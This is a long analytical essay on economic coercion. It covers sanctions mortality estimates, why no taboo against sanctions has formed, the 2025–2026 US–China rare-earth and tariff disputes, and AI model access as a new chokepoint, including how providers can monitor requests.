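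The estimates of child deaths were badly wrong. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace the error through two surveys. In 1995, researchers working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization used field staff supplied by Saddam Hussein's government to interview families in Baghdad, and estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When one of the researchers returned with outside supervisors, mothers did not confirm many of the deaths. In 1999, the UN children's agency, Unicef, ran a much larger survey, and the government again provided the interviewers in the centre and south of Iraq. The results there showed deaths before the age of five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s.

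Three large surveys conducted after the American-led invasion of 2003 contradicted this, all putting the rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 results, either in the field or during data entry, to get the sanctions lifted. In 2009 the UN quietly corrected its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 to 70 years. In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, still cited the false rate as evidence that the invasion had saved children's lives.

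Sanctions could have killed people in Iraq even without a spike in child mortality. Child mortality kept falling in Jordan and Syria while Iraq made little progress, and by 2010–2015 Iraq's rate was about twice theirs. Sanctions may have held back some improvement, although Dyson and Cetorelli think sanctions caused only a very small part of the damage done in Saddam's time. Their article doesn't cover older Iraqis. Still, Iraq no longer supports the claim that sanctions have killed more people than nuclear and chemical weapons.

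A more careful estimate covers most of the world. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a study in *The Lancet Global Health*, compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. The obvious difficulty is that governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already in trouble, where more people might have died anyway. Rodríguez and his co-authors tried several ways round this:

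- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones.
- They checked the timing, and found that deaths rose after sanctions began and not before. Infant mortality was about 6 per cent higher in the first three years and over 10 per cent higher after seven.
- They used countries' votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment. A country that votes differently from the United States is more likely to face American sanctions, but the votes themselves should not affect anyone's health.

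They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those imposed by the US or Europe without a matching UN programme, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000). The central estimate is several times the roughly 106,000 people killed in battle each year over that period, and close to some estimates of all deaths from war, including those of civilians. Small children accounted for about half the deaths from sanctions since 1970. The researchers found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, but they warn that they can't rule out a large one with the data they have.

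The confidence interval accounts for chance variation, but not for the possibility that the method is wrong. Governments at odds with Washington may also run their hospitals and economies badly, in which case the voting test would attribute deaths caused by bad policy to sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues reply that most of their results survive when they control for trade and economic policies. But non-economic sanctions, such as arms embargoes and travel bans, were also associated with higher mortality in several age groups. Most of these associations weakened when the researchers also accounted for economic sanctions, but the one for people aged 60 to 80 persisted. A travel ban seems unlikely to cause deaths in that age group, so some of the measured effect may come from the crises that provoke sanctions.

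Rodríguez (2024) wrote that causal relationships are difficult to establish from cross-country data, and recommended reading such studies together with studies of single countries. Iran has faced some of the longest and heaviest sanctions anywhere, but Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, points out that its life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed. He doesn't conclude that the sanctions were harmless. A 20-year study of Iran that he worked on found repeated problems with the supply and price of medicines and with keeping up treatment. Families and the health system may have partly absorbed these problems.

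Studies of single countries are weakened by having to estimate what would have happened without sanctions. In a dispute over Venezuela, three economists argued that its economy would have shrunk faster if the United States had not imposed them. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, calculates that their projection implies a fall of 98 per cent in national output, to $107 a person, which no country has ever recorded. His objection to that projection is persuasive, but he is also a party to the wider argument. He has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, and the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that has long criticised American sanctions, funded the *Lancet* study.

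Sanctions on whole economies probably kill people, since they reduce the money available for clinics, food and clean water. The figure of 564,000 deaths is much less certain. Even if it is right, the typical sanction is not as deadly as a war. The deaths would amount to about one person in 5,000 each year, spread over dozens of countries, while a serious war kills a far larger share of the population in one or two countries.

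### Slow and dispersed harm

A loss of one person in 5,000 is almost invisible to those living through it. When a child dies of diarrhoea in a district where children died of it before the sanctions, the death certificate doesn't mention sanctions. Researchers can find the extra deaths only by comparing thousands of records years later. A bombing happens at a known time and place and leaves damage that can be photographed. Mueller and Mueller thought Americans took so little notice of Iraq partly because deaths from sanctions are "statistical rather than dramatic".

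Responsibility is just as dispersed. Officials enforcing the sanctions on Iraq delayed a shipment of syringes for six months because someone might use them to make anthrax spores. They kept out chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, because Iraq might turn it into poison gas. Each decision had a defensible reason, and no single official decided that children should drink dirty water. Saddam Hussein shared the blame, because he could have complied and was slow to accept a programme that let him sell oil for food. Mueller and Mueller accept this but add that complying effectively meant giving up power and risking his life, which the governments imposing the sanctions knew he would not do.

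The difficulty of proving the cause of harm is probably a greater obstacle to a taboo on economic coercion than the slowness of the harm. Landmines also do their harm slowly. They kill and maim people one at a time, often years after a war, and nobody may know which soldier laid them. Campaigners still made them notorious within a few years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines started in 1992, and 122 governments signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines in December 1997. But an amputee can tell an audience what injured her, while a mother in a sanctioned country usually can't know whether her child would have lived without the sanctions.

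The landmine norm has also proved fragile. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia.

### Sanctions as siege

Some ethicists think sanctions look milder than they are because they are compared with the wrong kind of war. In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), the philosopher Joy Gordon compares them to a siege. When an army surrounds a city and cuts off its food, the sick, the old, the poor and the very young suffer first, and the soldiers and rulers suffer last because they control what food is left.

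Gordon's argument depends on how sanctions are supposed to work. Traditional just-war thinking forbids deliberate attacks on civilians but can excuse a commander who bombs an arms factory and kills some neighbours by accident, because their deaths do nothing to help him destroy it. A besieger has no such excuse, because he relies on the inhabitants' hunger to make their rulers surrender. Gordon argues that broad economic sanctions use civilians in the same way. She also rejects the defence that sanctions do more good than harm, since they so seldom achieve their main political aims.

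Sieges can be worse than more spectacular attacks. The philosopher Michael Walzer observed in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that more civilians died in the siege of Leningrad than in the bombings of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

George Lopez, a scholar of sanctions, replied to Gordon in the same journal that many sanctions are very unlike a siege. Freezing a general's bank account, for example, doesn't starve anyone. His point limits her argument but doesn't refute it, because she was mainly criticizing embargoes like the one imposed on Iraq. An asset freeze can also have broader effects when banks block more transactions than the sanctions require.

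The more common reply is that the alternative to sanctions is often war or doing nothing, and both can also kill civilians. If the Security Council had lifted all sanctions on Iraq in 1991, Saddam might have rebuilt his army and attacked a neighbour again. An ethics that forbids every measure that hurts civilians could leave a government with no response to aggression beyond verbal protest. Stanford CISAC's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* argues that sanctions do not avoid bloodshed in any morally important sense, because they can wreck health care for people who had no part in the dispute.

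The strength of the reply depends on whether war was the real alternative, as it was in Kuwait. For most of the six decades of the embargo on Cuba, the realistic alternative was ordinary trade. A narrower measure may also be available. In 1999 Mueller and Mueller proposed dropping most of the trade sanctions on Iraq and controlling only exports useful for weapons, as the West had done with the Soviet Union. That would have replaced much of the coercion with denial and harmed civilians far less. Gordon's argument is strongest against governments that ignore such options and keep a broad embargo going for years with little prospect of success.

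### Routine use by leading states

The leading states also have an interest in protecting a practice they use regularly. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth release of the largest public record of sanctions, which lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. The number in force rose by 31 per cent in 2021, 25 per cent in 2022 and 23 per cent in 2023, as governments added new sanctions much faster than they lifted old ones.

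The United States imposed sanctions on people or organisations in 11 countries in 1950 and in 113 countries in 2023. Its share of all sanctions in force fell to 32 per cent about a decade ago, rose to 47 per cent in 2020 and then levelled off. Other countries have taken up sanctions too, and African and Latin American governments increasingly impose them on their neighbours.

These figures exaggerate the number of sieges. The database lists each legal measure as a separate case, so a travel ban on a few judges can count as much as a trade embargo. Most American sanctions on friendly countries target particular people and companies, often for helping others to evade sanctions. But the database leaves out threats, so it misses coercion that succeeded without sanctions.

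Frequent use of economic coercion makes it harder to build up the record of abstention that Schelling thought valuable. A president may go four years without an occasion to use nuclear weapons, but would be tempted to use economic pressure almost every week. And once a country has a sanctions office, trained staff and a list of several thousand names, imposing more sanctions takes little effort.

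But routine use can't be the whole explanation, since saying that states routinely use economic coercion is close to restating that there is no taboo against it. Powerful states have abandoned profitable practices before. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations in the eighteenth century, banned the trade in 1807 and then used its navy to stop other countries' slave ships. The nuclear taboo also developed without first needing the strongest state's approval.

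### The missing movement

Abolitionists turned Parliament against the slave trade, and antinuclear movements did much to create the nuclear taboo. Economic coercion has never faced opposition on that scale. In 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, about reports that half a million Iraqi children had died. She answered, "we think the price is worth it". She later regretted the remark, but the Senate confirmed her unanimously as secretary of state eight months after she made it.

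Mueller (2000) wrote that the American public viewed these deaths with "remarkable indifference". Mueller and Mueller thought Americans accepted the sanctions mainly because they wanted a dangerous dictator removed or contained. The indifference did not come from hatred of Iraqis, since even at the height of the Gulf War 60 per cent of Americans said the Iraqi people were innocent of Saddam's policies.

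The sanctions on Iraq drew some protest. In *Sanctions on Iraq*, Rubin reports that Yale's student government voted in April 1999 to condemn them, but disputes the death toll that persuaded it. An American group called Voices in the Wilderness carried medicine to Iraq in defiance of the embargo. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme there, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned over the sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues regard the debate over Iraqi children as one of the main reasons governments moved towards narrower sanctions and humanitarian exemptions. By making sanctions look more humane, these changes may also have made them easier to keep.

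Antinuclear campaigners could appeal to people in New York and London who feared for their own lives, and in the 1950s to parents who worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk. Opponents of sanctions have less fear to appeal to, because citizens of countries that impose sanctions seldom fear becoming the target. But antislavery campaigners worked on behalf of strangers, so a campaign doesn't need supporters who fear for themselves.

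A greater difficulty may be that the people most likely to oppose state cruelty often want more sanctions. The campaign against apartheid in South Africa, the largest popular movement ever to take up economic coercion, demanded sanctions and in 1986 helped persuade Congress to impose them over President Reagan's veto. Many human rights groups now ask governments for sanctions on torturers and corrupt officials. They could still support a ban on starving civilians, but a taboo on all economic coercion would take away one of their few means of pressure.

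### The test of chemical weapons

Gas acquired a strong stigma despite killing relatively few people, which casts doubt on the common assumption that weapons become taboo by killing many people in horrible ways. By Mueller and Mueller's figures, gas caused less than 1 per cent of battle deaths in the First World War. It took over a ton of gas, on average, to kill one man. On the western front, 2 or 3 per cent of the soldiers injured by gas died, while conventional wounds were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal.

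In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price tries to explain why chemical weapons are stigmatized. He doubts that the stigma comes only from the nature of the weapons, since burning a man with a flamethrower or tearing him apart with a shell is not obviously kinder than choking him with gas. He also doesn't think armies gave up gas just because it was useless. Generals prepared to use it in both world wars, and Iraq found it effective against Iran in the 1980s.

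Price gives much of the credit to political accidents. At the Hague peace conference in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army yet had such shells, so most delegates thought they were giving up little. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that it made no sense to forbid gassing men while allowing navies to drown hundreds of sailors with a torpedo. In 1915 Germany broke the spirit of the agreement by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead of shells. After the war, the American chemical industry and its allies in the army advertised the power of gas, hoping to win tariff protection and research money. In Price's account, they helped convince the public that gas was a uniquely dreadful threat to cities, which strengthened the case for banning it.

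By the Second World War, gas was seen as different in kind from other weapons, and even Hitler did not use it on the battlefield as his armies collapsed. This was partly because both sides had large stocks and feared retaliation. The stigma was also weaker outside Europe, where Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops who could not retaliate with gas.

In Syria, foreign governments responded more forcefully to a gas attack than to a siege of part of the same area. In August 2013 the Syrian government fired sarin, a nerve gas, into Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were lower. More than 100,000 people had already died in the war, but within days President Obama was preparing to bomb Syria, and the Syrian government then agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. It also besieged Eastern Ghouta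 for about five years, and food and medicine ran desperately short. Foreign governments condemned the siege, but none prepared to bomb Syria to end it. Some of the difference is because the gas killed many people in one night, but air raids in the same war also killed people suddenly and did not provoke the same response.

The death toll of a weapon or practice therefore explains very little about whether it becomes taboo. Gas became taboo after killing relatively few people, while the blockade of 1914–1919 killed far more and led to no taboo. Revulsion matters, but some of the revulsion at gas came after the prohibition. A form of economic coercion could become taboo even if it killed few people, and proof that it killed many would not be enough to make it taboo.

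Timing probably helped as well. Governments banned gas shells before any army depended on them, whereas by 1919 the victors believed the blockade had won the war. The 1899 ban failed in the first major war that tested it, but it gave later campaigners a rule to restore. Opponents of economic coercion have never had a rule that the great powers accepted.

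## What restrains economic coercion without a taboo

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China began to require export licences for metals that American car factories needed. By November each government had suspended some of these measures. Each had learned how much the other could hurt it, though neither had come to think such measures wrong. Fear of retaliation is one restraint that works without a taboo. A government may also hold back because a measure would hurt its own economy, drive customers to other suppliers or meet resistance from allies, or a court may stop it.

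### The rare-earth standoff

On 4 April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Carmakers need these magnets for electric motors, steering systems and many smaller parts. China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Its share of magnet production was even higher.

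China did not ban these exports, but its officials approved them slowly, and buyers everywhere had to wait. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki paused production of its Swift car in Japan. In June the European association of car-parts makers said that China had approved only about a quarter of the licence applications submitted since April.

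By then the two governments had agreed to a first truce, under which the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 per cent for 90 days on 12 May and China cut its own from 125 per cent to 10. China was still slow to issue mineral export licences, so Washington restricted sales of chip-design software. In June each side agreed to ease its restrictions in return for the other doing the same. Farrell and Newman (2025), in *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, report that American officials acknowledged making concessions on chip controls to obtain the minerals. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that China had "cornered the market".

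The truce broke down in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, lithium-battery technology and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A German company might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to a Korean one, much as a Taiwanese chipmaker needs Washington's. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

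Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), and postponed the rule on subsidiaries (Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile* (2025)). China suspended the October controls and its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Most of the controls it suspended had not yet taken effect, and it kept the April licensing system that had closed the factories.

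A year later the truce was still in force, but only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). On 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January, but it still forbids sales of these minerals to American military users (Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). American officials complained that China had not kept all its promises on minerals and farm purchases. China said the new American rule on renting chips abroad broke the two leaders' understandings, and warned of countermeasures.

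*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, 2026) credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. The tariffs were also hurting American importers, so retaliation was probably not the only reason. Retaliation has limited how far each side goes, but both have kept adding new measures below that limit. It also protects only countries that can withhold something comparable to China's dysprosium, which Colombia could not do in January 2025 and Cuba cannot do now.

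### China's decrees and what licences tell Beijing

China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010 but lacked the means to use them systematically as leverage. In Farrell and Newman's account, it then copied the American system, passing an export control law in 2020 and, in 2024, rules on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. In spring 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees that make it riskier for foreign companies to obey other governments' restrictions.

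China's Decree 834 on supply chains is dated 31 March and was published on 7 April. It lets officials investigate foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese partners or discriminate against them, according to *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise. Officials can then forbid the company to trade with China and stop people who defy such an order from leaving the country. The wording may cover a company that stops supplying a Chinese customer to comply with American export controls. The commerce ministry issued procedures for these investigations on 24 June (Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026)).

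China's Decree 835, published on 13 April, covers foreign laws that apply outside their own territory, such as American secondary sanctions. Once the justice ministry identifies such a measure as unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue those who obeyed it, and the government can put foreign offenders on a "Malicious Entity List" and freeze their assets. A European bank could lose its American correspondent account for serving a Chinese company, or face a lawsuit in China for refusing to serve it. Debevoise notes that China had rarely used its earlier countermeasures, so the practical danger is hard to judge. China also has reason to be careful, because frightened foreign companies would invest less there.

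In October 2026 China widened its export controls again. Since 18 November exporters have needed licences for certain drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredger parts, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Two ministries also proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and requiring licences for 26 more, in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry said the aims included preventing misuse and "reinforcing the security bottom line" (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Foreign buyers of the tunnelling machines must promise not to pass them on to "sensitive" destinations without permission (Yeni Şafak's *China tightens drone export controls amid security concerns*). Those destinations include countries and regions in dispute with China.

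Licensing also gives Beijing information. An applicant normally has to say who will use the goods and for what. In 2025, companies seeking rare earths reported that Chinese officials also wanted production details and customers' names. From enough applications, officials can work out which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials, a panopticon effect that doesn't require access to communications cables.

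The technology proposal shows how much Beijing values such information. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies, including exports already under way, even though the list was only a draft (The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026)). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way to collect data before deciding what to license. Exporters of dredging equipment similar to the controlled kind must also supply technical details to prove theirs is exempt, and customs can hold the shipment while it checks (Global Times' *China announces optimized export controls on certain dredger-related items, effective November 18* (2026)).

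Decree 834 also repeats earlier bans on "unlawful" information-gathering about supply chains, which Debevoise thinks probably cover audits that Beijing has not approved. Foreign companies may therefore find it harder to study their dependence on China while Chinese officials learn more about it.

### How far exit goes

A target that finds another supplier can no longer be cut off, so the fear of driving targets away should discourage governments from overusing coercion. In 2016 the US treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, warned that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar. President Biden's officials later drafted a document to reserve sanctions for urgent security problems, but it shrank from 40 pages to eight pages of what Farrell and Newman call "toothless recommendations". Such efforts probably fail partly because the government that imposes a sanction gets any benefit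 soon, while its successors suffer the loss of leverage.

Targets also take longer than they would like to end their dependence. Refineries recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina from bauxite, and most producers outside China stopped producing it because Chinese gallium was cheaper. China first required licences to export gallium in August 2023. In 2025 it still made an estimated 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by The Business Times.

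But the world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, and American factories use only about 20. In October 2025 the United States and Australia announced plans for a plant in Western Australia to make 100 tonnes a year, and the Greek company Metlen plans to make 50. If both succeed and Chinese output stays at roughly 750 tonnes, China's share would fall to about 83 per cent. Losing Chinese gallium would then multiply costs by about 2.4 instead of 10, according to the earlier cost formula with an elasticity of 3. China could still make the new plants unprofitable by cutting its prices, unless governments supported them.

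Traders also find ways around a ban aimed at one country. In the five months after China stopped selling antimony to the United States, American companies imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in nearly the previous three years combined. Decree 834 may make it harder for companies to leave China permanently, because the law firm Debevoise cannot rule out that moving a supply chain out of the country could prompt an investigation.

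The most heavily sanctioned countries have moved furthest away from the dollar. By 2024 Russia and China said they were settling more than 90 per cent of their trade with each other in roubles and yuan. China's payment system, CIPS, handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) that year, 43 per cent more than in 2023. CHIPS, the private American system, moves that much in about 13 working days. The dollar was still on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades in April 2025. It made up about 57 per cent of the world's foreign reserves that year, down from more than 70 per cent in 2000, while the yuan made up about 2 per cent.

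A country that stops using the dollar can still depend on banks that use it, so paying in yuan did not fully protect Russia. In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Several large Chinese banks became reluctant to handle Russian payments in any currency because they risked losing their American business. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16 per cent lower than a year earlier.

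### When allies resist

Allies have occasionally forced the United States to retreat. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by forbidding European companies to supply it with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. Washington punished several of the companies but lifted the sanctions that November.

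European governments also tried to resist the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but failed. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to let European businesses trade with Iran without dollar payments. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Unlike the pipeline companies, which had large contracts to lose if they obeyed Washington, most European companies in 2018 had more to lose by defying it.

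Allies can resist more effectively when the coercer needs them to act under their own laws, as the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to impose export controls on chipmaking equipment. An ally that is itself the target has a harder choice, as the EU's reluctance to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument shows.

### Costs at home and the tariff ruling

Tariffs are expensive for the country that imposes them. On 9 April 2025, after investors sold off American government bonds, Trump suspended his highest new tariffs for 90 days on every country except China. That November he exempted beef, coffee and fruit from some tariffs as voters complained about prices.

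Withholding a scarce input can cost the coercer little. China exported about $3 billion of rare-earth magnets in 2024, less than a thousandth of its total exports. It could stop that trade for months without much harm to its economy, although the magnet makers suffered. The cost to the coercer is therefore a weak restraint where the target is most vulnerable, which is when an expensive factory depends on a cheap component.

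The U.S. Supreme Court imposed a firmer limit in February 2026. Trump had based his widest tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in two cases. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a president's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

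The ruling took away the fastest way to threaten tariffs. In January 2025, the White House had drafted the orders against Colombia under IEEPA within hours. But the act still lets a president block transactions, freeze property and ban imports or exports altogether, so the legal basis for most American financial sanctions is unchanged. A president can still use the act to ban goods but not to put a 10 per cent tariff on them. The judges were protecting Americans from a tax that Congress had not approved, and the interests of foreign targets played no part in their reasoning.

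The administration turned to other laws at once. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allowed tariffs for only 150 days. It then imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 countries under Section 301 of the same act, accusing them of tolerating forced labour (News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026)). On 25 November 2026 it proposed higher rates for 14 economies, on the ground that their governments encourage factories to produce more than markets demand. The new rates would absorb the forced-labour tariffs. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares them with those the court struck down:

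| Economy | Tariff struck down | Proposed tariff |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 20% |
| European Union | 15% | 15% |
| India | 25% | 25% |
| Singapore | 10% | 20% |
| Taiwan | 20% | 15% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35% |

Section 301 requires an investigation, public comments and a hearing, which starts on 25 January 2027. These steps make it harder to threaten a country at short notice, but the tariffs may last longer because they have a firmer legal basis. They can still be used to coerce. China's rate could rise to 40 per cent if it does not address American complaints, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026).

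Voters have not stopped the tariffs either. The proposal came three weeks after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, and 62 per cent of respondents in a post-election poll supported efforts to roll tariffs back (The Zimbabwe Mail's *Trump Trade Tariffs Target 14 Economies Including China, EU, and India* (2026)). The new Congress could pass a bill restricting the president's powers, but he would almost certainly veto it. Importers are challenging the forced-labour tariffs in court.

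### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Farrell and Newman argue in their 2025 essay that economic weapons are spreading as nuclear weapons once did. For two decades the United States was almost alone in exploiting the hubs of the world economy, but now its rivals and allies can too. When other countries built the atomic bomb, Washington had to remake its national security institutions, and Farrell and Newman think it must now do the same for economic security. They say the Trump administration is instead dismantling the expertise it needs, while China has adapted quickly and Europe has struggled.

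This is persuasive as an argument about institutions, since China needed laws, officials and information before it could make full use of its minerals. Expecting mutual vulnerability to produce the restraint that nuclear weapons have produced goes a step further, and several differences between economic and nuclear weapons make such restraint less likely.

Economic leverage is harder to see than a nuclear arsenal. A government can test a nuclear weapon or parade its missiles, and satellites can count silos, but economic leverage may be hidden deep in a supply chain. Many manufacturers knew little about their dependence on Chinese magnets until deliveries stopped in 2025. A threat deters only those who know about it, so a state with hidden leverage has reason to demonstrate it. Japan's experience in 2010 had given some warning, but Washington treated the danger as urgent only after China had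 acted. A comparable demonstration with nuclear weapons could be the disaster that deterrence exists to prevent.

Economic coercion also does its harm more slowly than a missile strike. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, while Ford's Chicago plant closed several weeks after China's controls began. The delay gives governments time to make a deal, and a surprise cut-off does not destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Economic conflict is therefore less dangerous, but also easier to start, because leaders can expect to stop before the damage is severe.

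Targets of economic coercion can replace a supplier, given time. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. If such projects succeed, China will have less leverage. A government that expects its leverage to fade may want to use it while it lasts, even though each use encourages targets to find other suppliers. Nuclear deterrence is more stable in this respect, because neither side can replace the cities the other threatens to destroy.

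Finally, unlike nuclear weapons, most economic weapons are held by private companies, which have their own interests. Companies can press for restraint, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang has done over chip controls. They can also smuggle, look for loopholes or refuse more business than the law requires. A company caught between American sanctions and Decree 835 may choose which government to disobey, so neither government can be sure how far its measures will spread or whether it can reverse their effects. Washington found this in 2016, when European banks stayed out of Iran after the US eased sanctions.

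## Access to AI as an instrument of coercion

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run the most capable AI models and let customers use them over the internet. A French hospital that uses one of these models sends text to a data centre and receives an answer. The hospital has no copy of the model, so it cannot keep using the model if the company withdraws it. On 12 June 2026, after an order from the US government, everyone using Anthropic's two newest models lost access to them within hours.

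### Four layers of access

Using AI requires chips, computing power in data centres, a model's weights and a running copy of the model. Someone can withhold each of these separately.

The United States can use export controls to block sales of the best chips almost anywhere, but buyers keep the chips they already have. The harm to them grows over months and years, as demand rises and competitors install newer chips.

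Many users rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A provider can close a customer's account on the day it decides to do so. A customer that has kept copies of its data and software can move to another provider if it finds one with spare capacity.

Weights are the billions of numbers a developer obtains by training a model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

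Most people use a model that the developer runs, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). A cut-off works fastest against these users because they have no copy of the model.

| Layer | Who can withhold it | What the user keeps | When a cut-off bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and the US government | Chips already installed | Months to years |
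| Cloud computing | The data-centre operator and governments with power over it | Copies stored elsewhere | Hours to weeks |
| Weights | The developer and its government | Copies already downloaded | Only when the user needs a newer model |
| Running model | The developer and its government | Past answers | Minutes to hours |

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies Farrell and Newman's chokepoint and panopticon effects to AI. It reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable available at the time. The hub is a handful of products and the data centres that serve them. If a developer withdraws a model, it disappears from every cloud at once, so changing cloud provider does not help.

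### What a provider can observe

An AI provider normally has to process a user's request in readable form. A SWIFT message contains names and an amount, but a request to an AI model may contain a draft contract, a company's source code or a ministry's plans. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers as they pass. For Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June, it also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

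This kind of monitoring can reveal a foreign government's operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool to break into about thirty companies and government bodies. The group's instructions had passed through Anthropic's servers, where the company could read them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

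Information that a provider sees can also reach its government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to tell American officials about significant patterns of misuse and to give them its threat reports before publication. That promise does not cover customers' ordinary work, but American authorities can use court orders to demand data that an American company has stored, even abroad. Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not have to share any data with the developer.

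### Rationing by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have rationed advanced chips by country. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have had almost none. The rule would have capped every other country's imports of computing power, by default at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could have doubled its country's cap by aligning its export controls and security rules with Washington's. This middle group included Poland, Israel and Switzerland, and several of its members objected.

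The rule also required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip in a large training run performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. The rule exempted published weights, and it did not stop foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the AI diffusion rule. Companies would have had to start complying two days later. Under the rule, governments would at least have known the terms in advance, but the Trump administration chose to negotiate with individual countries instead. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and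 limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to chips for a vast data-centre campus.

### The threat over digital taxes

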